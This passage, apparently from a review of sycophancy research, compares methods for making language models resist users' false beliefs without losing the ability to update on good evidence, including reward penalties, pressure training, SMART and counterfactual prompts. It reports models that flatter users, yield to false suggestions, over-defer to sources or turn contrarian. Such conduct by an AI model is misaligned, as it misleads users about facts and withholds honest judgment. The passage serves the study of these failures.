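Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty for each prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/*k*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀))

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(*k* × reward) over the base model's endorsements and *m*₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the example where endorsements earn an extra point, λ is 1. That cancels the advantage and returns endorsement of Sydney to 30%. If training would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

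This method changes the trained model less than any other way of keeping agreement from rising above the base model's level, so it is attractive to a developer who wants to keep the other benefits of training. But the proof doesn't show that the base model's level is good. The model in the example still tells 30% of these users that the capital is Sydney, when it should tell none of them that.

The penalty also applies only to beliefs that the developer knows to be false. For most policy questions, she has no list of false beliefs, and if she limited agreement on every prompt, she could prevent the model from agreeing with users who are right. Suppose users are right 70% of the time, and the base model endorses 60% of their true beliefs and 30% of their false ones, so it agrees with them 51% of the time overall. A model that judged every belief correctly would agree 70% of the time, so a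 limit of 51% would rule it out.

### Training against pressure

When a user challenges an answer, a model can change it for a good reason or a bad one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of change separately in four small open models. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion.

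The researchers then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. One set taught a model to keep a right answer under pressure, a second taught it to correct a wrong answer when it saw evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows how the results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed on new questions, in percentage points.

| Questions and training | Gives way to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the same note from the user |
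|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, against pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact-checking, combined | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Mathematics, against pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Mathematics, combined | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| Little-known facts, against pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Little-known facts, combined | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On the fact-checking questions, training models to resist pressure reduced good updating more than it reduced yielding. Adding examples of good updating to the training eliminated the loss in updating and kept most of the reduction in yielding. On little-known facts, training against pressure alone also improved updating.

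Across four models and four sets of questions, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but at least one measure of updating fell in nine of those 12. The other four cases all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more often afterward. Combined training improved one measure and worsened another in seven of the 16 cases, and no measure got worse in the other nine. Ma and colleagues count any decline, and in one of the seven cases it was only half a point. Other declines were substantial, such as in fact-checking, where Llama-3.2-3B updated on reference notes 24.3 points less often.

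Some of the lost updating may not have been a response to evidence. Before training, on a separate set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 91% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after reading a note. The only possible answers were true and false, so a model that switched whenever it received a second message would do well at correcting its mistakes without reading the evidence. Training it to stand firm would then appear to remove an ability it never had. Ma and colleagues can't rule this out because they used only notes that supported the right answer. But updating also fell on the mathematics questions, which have five options, so a model is much less likely to reach the right answer by switching blindly.

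Ma and colleagues also ranked the models' neurons by how much they contributed to yielding and, separately, to updating. The top 50 neurons in the two lists overlapped by 38% to 90%, which they interpret as evidence that the two behaviours share mechanisms. However, they compared both behaviours with a model that had received no second message, so part of the overlap may reflect how the models respond to any message about the answer.

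If the overlap explained the trade-off, models and tasks with less overlap should show less of a trade-off. The evidence for this is mixed. On little-known facts, pressure and evidence changed Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity in less similar ways than on the other questions, and the model avoided the trade-off. The similarity was slightly lower still for Gemma-3-4B on the same little-known facts, but training against pressure reduced its updating on notes from the user by 15.7 points.

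### Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and credible sources

A model that resists its users might be rejecting only their wrong answers, or it might be rejecting right ones too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They asked models factual multiple-choice questions and added a sentence endorsing an answer the model would not otherwise have given. They attributed the sentence either to the user or to a source that sounded reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. For half of the questions, the model's own answer was wrong and the sentence gave the right one. For the rest, the sentence gave a wrong answer.

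| | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 ignored most claims from credible sources, including correct ones, and treated an expert's statement almost like a user's guess. A test that measured only deference to users would not detect this and would rank Opus 5 far ahead. Sonnet 5 deferred too much to users. It also accepted 98% of claims from credible sources, and since half of the claims were false, it accepted at least 96% of the false ones.

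Whether that last figure shows a fault depends on how we judge a change of answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that we should judge it by the support available at the time, because the model doesn't know which claims are true. By that standard, it can be reasonable to follow an expert who turns out to be wrong.

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differ in many ways, and a model that is surer of its first answer will be harder for anyone to persuade, so comparing the two doesn't show what training against agreement does. To hold such differences fixed, the researchers also changed individual models' behaviour without retraining them. They told the models to resist users' unsupported claims, and in two open models they also adjusted internal activity directly. These measures reduced deference to credible sources as well as to users, although the instructions mentioned only users. The two reductions correlated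 at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

Such instructions can have other drawbacks. With one of them, Llama-3.1-8B changed 22% of its answers under users' influence, down from 57%, but its accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge also fell, from 57% to 36%.

An experiment that removed part of the model gives stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers chose 1,000 of a model's billions of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using only examples of deference to users, and set them to zero. Llama-3.1-8B then changed 38% of its answers under users' influence, down from 57%. On questions the model had got wrong, a credible source's endorsement of the right answer had about half its earlier effect on the log-odds of that answer. Most other abilities barely changed, and zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

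When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples of deference to users reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights, while a selection based on plain factual recall shared about 1%. Since most of the weights selected for credible sources differed from the original ones, it may be possible to reduce one behaviour without the other, although nobody has yet shown how to do so reliably.

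Another experiment tested whether models agree in order to please the user. The researchers told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's. The models therefore seem to treat a user's belief as evidence and give it too much weight, which would explain why suppressing agreement also affects their response to good evidence. This applies only to factual claims. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce flattering feedback on users' work or excessive support for their moral views.

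### Methods that kept valid corrections

Some methods have made models more resistant to false suggestions while leaving them open to true ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called SMART. It searches many possible chains of reasoning, rewards each step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer, and adds a reward if the final answer is right.

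One test for over-correction used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer to each, adding "I am not sure". The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B accepted these suggestions, alongside its accuracy when users stated something false. With no suggestion, its accuracy was 56.7%.

| Method | Right despite a false suggestion | Accepts a true suggestion |
|---|---|---|
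| Asking the model to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The three models in Beigi and colleagues' study accepted only 27% to 47% of true suggestions after being fine-tuned to disagree, compared with 65% to 80% after SMART. They don't report how many the untreated models accepted, so SMART may still have reduced acceptance somewhat.

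The table's two columns need to be read together, because a model that thinks step by step accepts most true suggestions only by accepting nearly all suggestions. Training a model to resist suggestions loses more correct answers when users are better informed. If true suggestions made up more than about 35% of a mix of the two tests, the step-by-step model would give more right answers overall than the model fine-tuned to disagree.

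A hesitant user who happens to be right has offered no evidence, so her remark would count as unsupported under Ma and colleagues' test. A model can accept such remarks when they are true and reject them when they are false only if it can recognise the right answer itself. That is plausible for factual questions but less so for rent caps, where the model might have to rely on how often the economist is right. SMART also needs correct answers to calculate its rewards, and these are seldom available for policy questions.

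*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tried to reduce agreement with a prompt instead of training. The study asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a remark leaning one way or the other, such as "It is certainly the case". Its score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more often a model says yes when the remark leans towards yes than when it leans towards no. A score of zero means the remark's direction makes no difference.

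Their prompt asks the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then if it ignored the user. Charles Lord and colleagues had reduced bias in people with a similar method. For the most confident remarks, the prompt cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40, or roughly 25 times as many yeses, to 0.02. Telling models not to be sycophantic worked less well, and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

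The counterfactual prompt overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against its users' views. When users were most confident, the model said yes to those who favoured yes only about 42% as often as to those who favoured no. This resembles contrarian advice, though it came from a prompt rather than a reward for disagreement.

Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether a model using their prompt would still respond to evidence. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, its answers still moved in the direction of the evidence. They tested only that model, so the result doesn't show whether the others, Haiku 4.5 in particular, remained as responsive.

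### Stated beliefs and recorded priors

These studies show that suppressing agreement can make a model less responsive to good evidence. None of them tests adjusting ratings for evaluators' prior beliefs, so they don't measure how much expertise that adjustment would remove from a panel's ratings.

One reason is that the researchers decided how often the stated beliefs were true. Half were true in the comparison of Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, and all were true in the test of whether SMART accepts valid corrections. In a panel of economists, that share depends on what the economists know, and it largely determines whether adjusting for their prior beliefs helps or harms.

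A model that reads a user's opinion can learn to ignore it, and may learn to ignore other people's evidence as well. The panel's adviser also differs because it writes its advice without seeing any priors, so a penalty for matching them can't teach it to disregard what an economist tells it. The penalty could still teach it to avoid the views that economists usually hold, which is the incentive problem described earlier. Both problems could arise if economists discussed the questions with the adviser during training.

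In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from a model's reward. Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment, which is the closest to the rating correction. Using the corrected reward to choose the best of several answers reduced sycophancy. But the measure covered agreement with users' stated views, not with the priors of the people whose ratings had shaped the reward. The fall in sycophancy also doesn't show whether the corrected reward still scored sound advice as accurately when the model agreed with a well-informed user.
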